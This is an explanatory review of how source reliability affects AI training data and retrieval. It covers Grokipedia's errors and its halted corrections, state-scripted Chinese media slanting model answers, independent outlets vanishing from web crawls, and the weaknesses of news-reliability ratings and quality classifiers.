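How often an article cites poor sources doesn't measure its accuracy. An unreliable website can get a date right, and citing an excellent newspaper doesn't support a claim the newspaper never reported. An article about a conspiracy theory may also have good reason to cite the people who spread it. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count" cites InfoWars twice for what InfoWars itself published, and those sentences may well be accurate. But readers get no warning about the site, and counting false statements wouldn't reveal that omission.

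There is much less evidence on actual errors. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, examined where the wording of some articles differed from Wikipedia's. The new material lacked references, cited sources that did not support it, or made misleading or opinionated claims.

Other checks come from two people who read the articles about themselves and traced false statements to poor sources. In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has since become one of its critics, traced several inaccuracies in his entry to bad sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reports that her entry falsely accused her research team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, and traces the claim to a commentator she considers a crank.

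Adair, who founded PolitiFact and now teaches journalism, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. At Grokipedia's rate of one error every 175 words, a 700-word article would have had four, so the difference in length explains only part of the gap. Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up entirely. A second article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name and gave him 19 years in the minor leagues.

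These three people knew the facts of their own lives better than any other reviewer could, but they knew which encyclopedia they were reading, and that could have biased their judgments. Entries on three people are also too few to estimate an error rate for a site that now has more than six million articles.

Despite his criticisms, Adair credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the internet, adding context that Wikipedia often lacks, and giving some balance to articles that need it. He says Wikipedia's article about him has no errors but dwells on minor events, underplays larger ones and includes no criticism of his work.

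It is hard to tell how much of this is due to single ownership, because Grokipedia also differs from Wikipedia in being written by a language model, Grok. Merging two men called Bill Adair is a typical language model mistake that Grok might have made under any owner. Musk's influence is more plausible in what the articles emphasize. Triedman and Mantzarlis note that the article on the British politician Keir Starmer includes a criticism that Musk had made. They also found that articles on controversial topics are less similar to Wikipedia's than other articles are (0.73 against 0.82). But they read only a handful of articles for slant and say that is far too few to settle the matter.

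### Five months without corrections

A clearer effect of having one owner appeared in 2026. Around April 24, Grokipedia stopped changing.

DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted the indisputable fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on June 12. Other users had been suggesting the same update since June 13, and their suggestions were still waiting too.

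They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. None of the edits had been accepted or rejected in the previous three months, and 13,002 were still "in review". They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and the text was the same in every pair. A surge of junk submissions is unlikely to explain the halt, since about 97% of submissions were factual updates and Grok had approved 76.5% of those before the halt.

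xAI announced nothing. One frequent contributor wrote that someone at the company had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all the suggestions that came from humans, and they had no more say in the matter than anyone else.

The public record of edits had also become unreliable. Grok seems to have rewritten much of the site on March 14, and afterward the log listed many previously accepted edits as rejected. Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales were now marked as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

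Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September, according to Adair, who still calls the site "a hot mess". During the five-month halt, no reader could get anything corrected, including a false statement about themselves. Errors can last longer on Wikipedia, where problem citations of retracted papers often remain for years, but any reader who notices one can remove it. Other AI systems cite Grokipedia, so its uncorrected errors can also appear elsewhere.

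The halt changed the source's governance without changing its prose. Someone watching the correction process could have noticed the change within weeks, as DiResta and Robertson did.

### Government scripts in Chinese training data

A government can direct hundreds of outlets at once and suppress whatever contradicts them. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department has newspapers print government-scripted articles. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this material from training data to the answers of commercial models (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature, May 2026).

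The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and called the combined set "state-coordinated media".

The first study searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection built from web crawls. It counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a third text. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of Chinese Wikipedia pages in the collection.

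The share of matching documents was much higher for those about Chinese leaders and institutions, at 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword, but stayed close to the overall rate for those about soccer and the weather. An unusually large part of what a model learned about Chinese politics from this collection would therefore come from text with official wording.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from websites that the researchers could identify as government or news sites. Weighting sources by domain would therefore leave most of the scripted text in the data, even if Chinese government and news sites were given no weight. To find the rest, a developer would have to search for the wording itself.

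Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so their second study tested what the models had memorized. They took about 1,000 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and asked them to complete the rest. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they reproduced phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The models had probably seen such text in training, but memorizing a phrase does not show that the opinions they express follow it.

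### How scripted news changed a model's answers

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect by giving extra training to separate copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. One copy got Chinese news scripted by the government, another got unscripted news from state-controlled Chinese media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date, and the last got a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of news. The researchers then asked each copy 144 questions about China and compared its answers with those of the original model.

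After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

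Articles that the government wrote itself had a larger effect than other articles from state-controlled outlets about similar events. Tighter control or repetition may explain the difference. Waight and colleagues suggest that models pick up ideas more easily when the phrasing hardly varies. If so, a company or charity that sent every newspaper the same text might have a similar effect.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to commercial models. The scripted articles were concentrated at the end of training, whereas in a normal run they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but that doesn't remove this difference.

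Researchers looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. If Chinese training text is responsible, the answers to the Chinese questions should be more favorable to the Chinese government. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabeled GPT-3.5 answers, with both answers in the same language. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so about half the time, so the answers to Chinese questions were not simply more positive about everything.

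When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. The judge chose the Chinese answer 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% and 88.2% of the time for Anthropic's smaller and larger models. The pattern was the same in the fifth study, which used questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

This pattern may have causes other than state media. People writing in Chinese may be more favorable to China than people writing in English, even without official direction. Censorship also removes criticism, which would make the remaining text more favorable even if no article were scripted. Censorship is still government control, but down-weighting state outlets would not restore the criticism it removed.

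The last study compared 37 countries, each with a language that has at least 70% of its speakers living there. The country's own media therefore probably supply much of the training text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked roughly 134 questions about each country, in its own language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or leaned slightly the other way.

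This comparison is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, in how much they publish online and in what their citizens think, and any of these could affect the answers. The result held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish instead of English, and with other measures of press freedom. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six.

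The models in the main studies were old by the time of publication, so the researchers repeated the memorization tests, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the 37-country tests on the newest models then available. They report that the results replicated, which means the gap between languages is not unique to GPT-3.5.

The six studies are good evidence that controlled text can slant a model. However, they measured how favorable answers were to a government, not how accurate they were, and a favorable answer can be true. The studies therefore don't show how many more false statements a model makes as a result of the controlled text.

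### Independent outlets disappear from the crawls

Governments in many countries run or fund news outlets, from the BBC to Russia's RT. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for such outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for training language models. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. They labeled each outlet as controlled or independent using State Media Monitor, a database that assesses ownership, funding and editorial control.

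In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

Li and colleagues attribute the later jump to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. They infer this from the page counts, which fit the explanation well, but changes in crawling methods may also have contributed.

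By the same paper's figures, all state media together made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so the 93% does not imply a large volume of propaganda.

| Share of all English pages in the crawl | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

By this calculation, controlled outlets had only a slightly larger share of the English web pages in 2025 than in 2013, but the independent outlets had nearly disappeared.

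Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. This matters most for the United States, which has more English pages in the dataset than any other country. State Media Monitor moved the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025, so articles that Voice of America published in 2015 count as controlled. Even with the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. The controlled category also includes Al Jazeera, and Li and colleagues stress that they are not judging whether any outlet tells the truth.

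A newspaper that lives on subscriptions loses money if a chatbot gives its reporting away, and Waight and colleagues mention that the New York Times is suing to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment. But a government that wants to spread its views has good reason to leave its articles free and open to crawlers, and its outlets don't need a paywall because they are publicly funded. A developer who uses whatever a crawl collects therefore gives more weight to publishers who want to be copied.

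Changing the weights would not fully solve this, because a developer can't give more weight to articles that are not in the collection. Repeating the few that remain would restore the independent outlets' share but not their missing reporting. Paying for access, as the developers of Soofi S did with German newspapers, would work better. The loss mostly affects recent news. FineWeb keeps its older crawls, so a model trained on the whole collection still gets the independent articles from 2015, but it will have far fewer about 2025.

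State media makes up a much larger share of pages in some languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). Controlled outlets supply 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the collection. These outlets may not all be Chinese, because the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur, is also labeled as controlled for 2025.

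A high share of state media isn't always a sign of government control. The share is 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, 6.8% in Māori and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, and all of the state media pages in these languages come from independent public broadcasters. Excluding all state media would remove some of the best text in these languages. In Uyghur, excluding only government-controlled outlets would still remove a tenth of a very small supply of text.

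For Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because the two teams used different collections. Waight and colleagues also searched for the wording wherever it appeared, while Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own domains. The lower figure therefore probably excludes a good deal of official text that other sites have copied.

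### Answering questions from state media

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model looks up state media before it answers. They used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. A question about Crimea, for example, comes in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Four models from 2024 answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media articles.

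The two sides in such a dispute can differ greatly in how much they publish. For a separate part of the study, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. On most topics about Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the factual statements. One Russian outlet writes that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet writes that Russia annexed it. A search program that ranks only by relevance would return far more of the Russian version.

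When the articles in the retrieval test came only from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest for English articles, which governments mostly publish for foreign readers. Li and colleagues suggest that these articles may be more slanted than those for readers at home, or that English text may sway models more easily. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

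They also measured how often the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and type of source, raised it in 2 and made no difference in 6. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8, which is to be expected because the answers were scored against Wikipedia. Agreement with Wikipedia is also a questionable measure of truth for disputed territories.

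Li and colleagues' experiment tests the effect of national perspective more than editorial control. The articles came from the whole dataset, which includes independent broadcasters such as the BBC, and the researchers did not compare controlled outlets with independent ones. An independent broadcaster might pull a model towards its own country's claims nearly as much as a controlled one would.

One possible remedy is to let the model search the state media of every country that claims a territory. When this was tested, the answers depended less on the language of the question, for every model and both types of state media. But agreement with Wikipedia, used here as the measure of accuracy, was lower than in any other setting.

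## How good are ratings of source reliability?

Triedman and Mantzarlis judged Grokipedia's citations using existing ratings of websites, and Li and colleagues took their state-media labels from an existing database. A developer who wanted to weight sources would probably start the same way, because checking thousands of sites from scratch would take years. Several organizations publish ratings, but they assess quite different things.

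### What NewsGuard gives points for

The company NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
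| Corrects errors openly | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

The criteria on corrections, ownership and the people in charge concern governance most directly, and together they carry 25 points. The last two only require disclosure, so a newspaper whose owner approves every front page can still earn their combined 12.5 points if it names the owner and the editor and discloses any conflicts of interest. NewsGuard considers who can overrule the editors in one case. A government-owned outlet that uncritically repeats its government's false claims may fail the first criterion, especially if no effective charter protects its independence.

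NewsGuard calls sites with fewer than 60 points unreliable. A site that failed only the first criterion would get 78 and the label "Generally Credible". Failing the first is also a listed reason for failing the second, but a site that failed both and passed the other seven would get exactly 60, so NewsGuard still wouldn't call it unreliable. It would probably lose the points for corrections too if it left its false claims up. An anonymous specialist who never made a mistake would get only 70, losing 17.5 points for withholding the names of the owner, editor and writers and 12.5 for having no corrections to publish.

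Senior editors at NewsGuard review each rating, and the company contacts a site before publishing a failing mark. Sites' objections sometimes succeed. Nieman Lab reported that NewsGuard admitted a mistake and changed part of its rating of the Daily Mail's website after a news executive there complained. NewsGuard also says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some may have become more accurate, but a site can quickly add an ownership page without checking its articles more carefully.

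### Other ways to rate a source

Reviewers at Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, read a sample of a source's output and may also look at its editorial policies, correction records and ownership filings. The site scores factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher is worse. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a study that relies on these scores, sets the threshold for "low" at 7. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, failing to disclose owners, authors, funding or location heavily influences the factuality score. The score therefore partly measures governance, and combining it with a separate governance rating risks counting the same information twice.

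Ad Fontes Media comes closer to measuring what a source publishes because, according to its *Methodology*, it scores individual articles or episodes and builds the source's overall score from those. At least three analysts, with left, right and center views, read each article. They judge its reliability and bias, which is less thorough than checking every claim in it.

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", which are sources they have argued about repeatedly. Each entry records the consensus of past discussions, with labels from "generally reliable" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors are supposed to consider a source's editorial oversight and its reputation for fact-checking, but there is no points system. A source nobody has argued about won't be on the list, however good or bad it is. The Croatian edition also showed that a community's judgment of sources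 depends on who controls the community.

The State Media Monitor, which Li and colleagues used, rates outlets almost entirely on their governance. Its researchers ask whether the state provides most of an outlet's funding, whether it controls the outlet's ownership or governing bodies, and whether it controls editorial decisions. They then place the outlet at one of seven levels, from state-controlled to independent public media. Li and colleagues reduced these seven levels to two.

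The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, also looks at procedures. A newsroom reports on matters such as its ownership, editorial guidelines and handling of complaints, and an outside auditor can then certify it. The auditor checks the procedures but does not fact-check articles. Newsrooms take part voluntarily, so an excellent newspaper that never applied lacks certification just as one that would have failed does.

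The State Media Monitor and the Journalism Trust Initiative are better than NewsGuard for testing whether governance predicts accuracy, because they don't score articles. NewsGuard's total score already includes the errors its analysts found, so it could correlate with accuracy even if governance had no bearing on accuracy.

### How far do the raters agree?

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains. Three sets came from the commercial or independent raters above. The others were trust scores from eight professional fact-checkers, a compilation of lists of problematic sites, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources. They converted every set to a scale from 0 to 1. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

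Here are some of the scores, leaving out the Iffy index. NewsGuard allows researchers to publish only a few of its own.

| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Compiled lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
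| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The raters put most sites in roughly the same order, which is what a correlation measures, but their scores for the same site can be far apart, as they are for Common Dreams. Those differences matter to a developer who multiplies a source's share by its score. Using a cut-off instead doesn't avoid the problem. A threshold of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, though much of that gap comes from which sites each group chose to rate.

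The six sets also represent fewer than six independent opinions. The Iffy index takes its list from the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates lowest, and Lin and colleagues gave a perfect 1 to every site that was not on it. The site whatdoesitmean got a 1 this way, although the fact-checkers gave it 0.00.

Lin and colleagues then merged the ratings into one score per site. Since most sites had only some of the ratings, they estimated the missing ones and extracted the single dimension that explained the most variation between sites, 68%. They had tried several ways of estimating the missing ratings and kept the one that produced the highest average correlation between raters, so the 68% may slightly overstate the agreement. The merged score has become a standard target for programs that predict credibility.

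### Why agreement is not accuracy

Lin and colleagues suggest that raters agree because the differences in quality are real. That is probably part of the reason, especially for the worst sites, but raters can also agree because they apply the same rules or copy from one another. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organizations and describes their criteria as similar and inspired by principles of good journalism. If two raters both deduct points for a missing ownership page, they will agree on that deduction for every site without one, whether or not such pages are related to accuracy.

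Copying is harder to see in larger collections of ratings. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries by combining existing ratings. One input is a ranking of the world's leading universities, and Science Feedback gave all 892 university domains from it the highest possible score. The ranking measures academic excellence, not the reliability of the press releases, student newspapers and personal home pages that a university's domain may also carry.

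Experts can disagree about what credibility means, too. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had journalists, climate scientists, journalism students and paid online workers rate the same 50 articles on climate and the environment. The averaged ratings of about 15 students or workers had a correlation of 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists'. When the experts explained their ratings, the journalists stressed the publication's reputation, while the scientists stressed accuracy and evidence. The study had only three experts of each kind, but it still gives good reason to doubt that matching journalists' opinions is the same as being right about the climate.

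A direct test of the ratings would take a random sample of claims from sites at every rating level, have people check them without knowing the source, and see whether the error rate falls as the rating rises. Lin and colleagues compared raters only with each other. Existing fact-checks are a poor substitute because fact-checkers pick claims that already look doubtful and cover very few sites. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, looked up 2,672 mostly low-rated domains in Google's database of fact-checks and found entries for 67.

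NewsGuard's analysts do look for false claims, so a very low score is some evidence of actual errors. But a reliability prior would need to reflect how much more often claims are true on a site with 90 points than on one with 70, and a developer can't work that out from the scores because they aren't error rates.

### Asking a language model instead

Language models are appealing as raters because they can rate a site in seconds. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the home page text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". NewsGuard rated about half the sites reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable.

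The models did worse on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, so a developer filtering with either would discard about a third of the outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable. All six models were more likely to reject reliable outlets on the right than those on the left or in the center. Loru and colleagues think this comes from the training data rather than from partisan preferences. They think extremist language and misinformation often appear together there, and that the models wrongly extend the association to ordinary conservative journalism.

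The home page seems to have mattered little. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a combined measure of accuracy (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models must have relied largely on information about the outlets in their training data, so their ratings reflect reputation more than a fresh inspection. Using such ratings to choose the next model's training data would pass on the same reputations, including any that are undeserved.

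Loru and colleagues also had 50 ordinary readers and an automated system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same review procedure. Both picked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. The system regularly ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, while the readers often ranked it last and paid more attention to tone and writing. The comparison covered only 27 Italian outlets. The readers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The system identified every unreliable outlet but wrongly judged many reliable ones unreliable.

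An older experiment also found that models underrate reliable outlets. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, asked several models to label outlets as low, mixed or high in factuality, and compared the answers with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The best model, Llama 3 70B, correctly labeled 79% of the low outlets but only 56% of the high ones. Its overall accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below the 57.1% it would have scored by answering "high" every time.

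Mujahid and colleagues got much better results with an indirect method. They asked 18 questions about each outlet, such as its stance on gun control, and trained a small program to predict the label from GPT-3.5's answers. The program was right 80.6% of the time, but it was more accurate for popular and American outlets, which training data presumably describes most fully.

### Predicting ratings from links and text

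In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2026) tried to predict websites' credibility from their text and links. They used Common Crawl to build monthly maps of 45 to 50 million domains, joined by more than a billion links. For each site, one program turns the text of its pages into a list of numbers representing the content. A second program, called a graph neural network, makes another list from the links. It repeatedly combines each site's numbers with those of the sites it is linked to, so the list can also reflect sites several links away. A small final network uses both lists to predict a credibility score from 0 to 1.

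Training and testing both used the merged scores from Lin and colleagues as the correct answers. The average errors on the December 2024 map were as follows.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Give every site the same score | 0.167 |
| Ask GPT-5-mini, giving only the domain | 0.162 |
| Ask GPT-5-mini, with web search | 0.158 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Page text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
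| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

An error of 0.107 is about the distance between the New York Times (0.86) and the Guardian (0.75) on the merged scale. The best version's largest error was 0.515, roughly the distance between the Washington Post and Breitbart. So the method can usually distinguish a good site from a terrible one, but it can't be trusted to rank two decent newspapers. Most of the improvement comes from the text, which is what a badly run site can most easily imitate. The program is also scored against other people's ratings, so a perfect score would only mean that it had reproduced those ratings, including any mistakes.

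Kondrup and colleagues also trained a yes-or-no version on 662,575 labeled domains. It reached 85% accuracy, compared with 53% for always guessing the same answer. Nearly all of the labels came from lists of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A program trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full test. The 85% is therefore mainly evidence about detecting phishing, which is a different problem from identifying bad journalism.

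CRED-1 is simpler and covers only sites with a bad reputation. Loth and colleagues merged two public lists, OpenSources and the Iffy index, and put each site in a category such as "fake" (0.0), "unreliable" (0.2) or "mixed" (0.5). The category has a weight of 0.50 in the final score. The Iffy index's score and the number of fact-checked claims have weights of 0.15 each, and the site's popularity and age have 0.05 each. These weights add up to only 0.90, and Loth and colleagues do not account for the rest. A site on Google's list of dangerous sites can score at most 0.05.

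When a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category, and 97.5% of the sites have no fact-checks. For those sites, the category and the Iffy score together determine at least 80% of the result, and both usually come from Media Bias/Fact Check. The overall score therefore contains less new information than its list of inputs suggests. The fact-check signal also counts checked claims regardless of the verdicts, and the formula rewards older sites, although Loth and colleagues conclude that age is not a strong signal of misinformation.

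### One score for a whole site

Nearly all of these ratings give a site a single score. Suppose 80% of a website's claims are about sports and 20% are about health, and that 2% of the sports claims and 30% of the health claims are wrong. The site's overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%.

Suppose one website gets 30% of its health claims wrong but less than 10% of its claims wrong overall, while a second gets 10% wrong on every subject. Ratings that measured overall accuracy perfectly would rank the first site higher. A system that used those ratings to choose a source for a question about a drug's side effects would then pick the first site, despite its higher error rate on health. Better raters would not fix this, because both overall scores are correct.

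Wikipedia's editors rate some sources separately by subject. They rate Rolling Stone as generally reliable on culture, but they rate its coverage of political and social issues since 2011 as generally unreliable. The same approach could work for training data or retrieval, but someone would have to rate a source separately for each subject, and a program would have to decide which subject each article belongs to.

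The opposite mistake, underrating an accurate article, is also common. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reprint articles from good sources, such as the Associated Press. A low weight for the site would reduce the influence of an accurate agency report just because the crawler found it there.

### Unrated sites and old ratings

The 11,520 domains that Lin and colleagues scored are about 0.02% of the domains in one of the CrediBench maps, and Science Feedback's 24,000 are only 0.05%. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* claims to cover more than 95% of online engagement with news, using over 35,000 sources that include television and podcasts. Both can be true because readers' attention goes to relatively few outlets. But a web crawl also collects pages that hardly anyone reads and many that are not news. For most domains, the weight would depend on the default the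 developer chose for unrated sites.

Language models don't fill this gap very well. Without web search, GPT-5-mini declined to rate about 20% of the domains in Kondrup and colleagues' news test and about 40% of those in the larger test, almost always because it had too little information. With search, the figure fell to about 5%, though its ratings remained poor. Coverage is also thinner outside English. Most of the sites in CRED-1's two source lists are in English, and Ad Fontes concentrates on the United States.

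Ratings also go out of date. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, a change of ownership or leadership leads to an immediate review, which would help if a newspaper's new owner closed its corrections desk. NewsGuard might still find little to mark down at first, because one of its tests for corrections is whether the site has published any in the last 12 months, and those published before the desk closed would count.

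Researchers often use ratings that are years old. CrediBench combines pages from late 2024 with scores that Lin and colleagues assembled from 2022 ratings, and CRED-1, released in 2026, still includes a list first compiled in 2016. Pretraining data also contains articles from many years, and a current rating can be wrong for an outlet's older work, as the 2025 label was for Voice of America's articles from 2015.

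## Do the quality classifiers that select training data measure reliability?

Most domains in a web crawl have no published rating, so many developers rely on quality classifiers, which need no information about the publisher. The word "quality" can lead people to assume that this filtering has already dealt with unreliable sources.

### How a quality classifier works

A developer begins with a trusted set, a fairly small collection of text they consider good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. A program represents the content of each trusted document, and of an equal number of ordinary web pages, as a list of numbers. The developer trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, uses it to score the pages in the web crawl, and keeps the top-scoring fraction.

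The fraction of web text that survives filtering can be very small. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a sample of Common Crawl through the filters used to build DCLM, an open training collection, in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Simple rules, such as dropping repetitive or non-English pages, left 13% of the tokens. Removing duplicates and applying the quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%.

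Developers choose very different trusted sets. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages of WebText. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that DCLM's trusted set consists mostly of GPT-4 conversations. These have no publisher or corrections process. Even if the trusted set is Wikipedia, the web pages that resemble it have not gone through Wikipedia's disputes and reverts.

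If the classifier were perfect, the score of a document x would be:

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Here p_HQ(x) is how common documents like x are in the trusted ("high-quality") set, and p_LQ(x) is how common they are on the ordinary ("low-quality") web. Two invented examples of x are an accurate report of a town council meeting and a worksheet of physics problems.

| Document | How common in the trusted set | How common on the web | Score |
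|---|---|---|---|
| Council report | 6 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60 |
| Physics worksheet | 3 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 | 3 / (3 + 0.2) = 0.94 |

The council report is twice as typical of the trusted set, but it scores much lower because the web has many pages like it. The score depends as much on how unlike the web a page is as on how like the trusted set it is.

The formula does not include truth, though truth could affect the score indirectly. If false statements were rarer in the trusted set than on the web, a perfect classifier would give documents containing them a lower score. But it would have to detect the false statements, and real classifiers work from word counts or a compact numerical summary of the page. A report that gave the council's budget as $30 million instead of $3 million would probably get almost the same score as an accurate one.

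### Higher test scores without a closer match

Nait Saada and colleagues, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained small models on web text they had filtered with five different trusted sets. In general, the stricter the filter, the better the models did on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

They also measured how well each model predicted the text of the trusted set. If stricter filtering selected web pages that were more like the trusted set, these predictions should have kept improving. For four of the five sets, all except the one made of ARC-Easy questions themselves, the predictions improved up to a point and then got worse. With two of those four, strict filtering produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

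The formula explains this result. When the researchers divided one trusted set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the highest-scoring group but made them much worse for the lowest. In effect, the filter also discards the part of the trusted set that looks like the ordinary web. In the invented example, a strict filter would drop the council reports, even though the developer included many of them in the trusted set.

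Filtered text can be better for training than the trusted set used to select it. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of AI-generated answers, to pick the top 20% of a web crawl, which became their new trusted set. They then trained a second classifier to recognize that set and kept the top 1% of the text it scored. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the new trusted set. Because that set also came from the web crawl, the experiment does not show that filtered web pages are better than a source such as a library of textbooks.

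The classifiers can also learn irrelevant differences. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so a classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Leaving out OpenOrca's shortest documents did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also used shorter web pages as the examples of ordinary text.

A developer who uses Wikipedia as the trusted set therefore can't assume that the selected pages will be as accurate, since they may not even be much like Wikipedia overall. The gains on science questions do show that the model knows more school science, but they are little evidence of whether the selected pages are right about last year's election.

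### The GPT-3 filter and school newspapers

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports the most direct test of whether a quality score tracks reliability. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a public copy of WebText from a sample of Common Crawl, using only single words and pairs of words. It told the two groups apart about 92% of the time.

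They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match to data on each school and its area. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, tended to score higher. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with an increase of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- a share of urban residents 14 points higher
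- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

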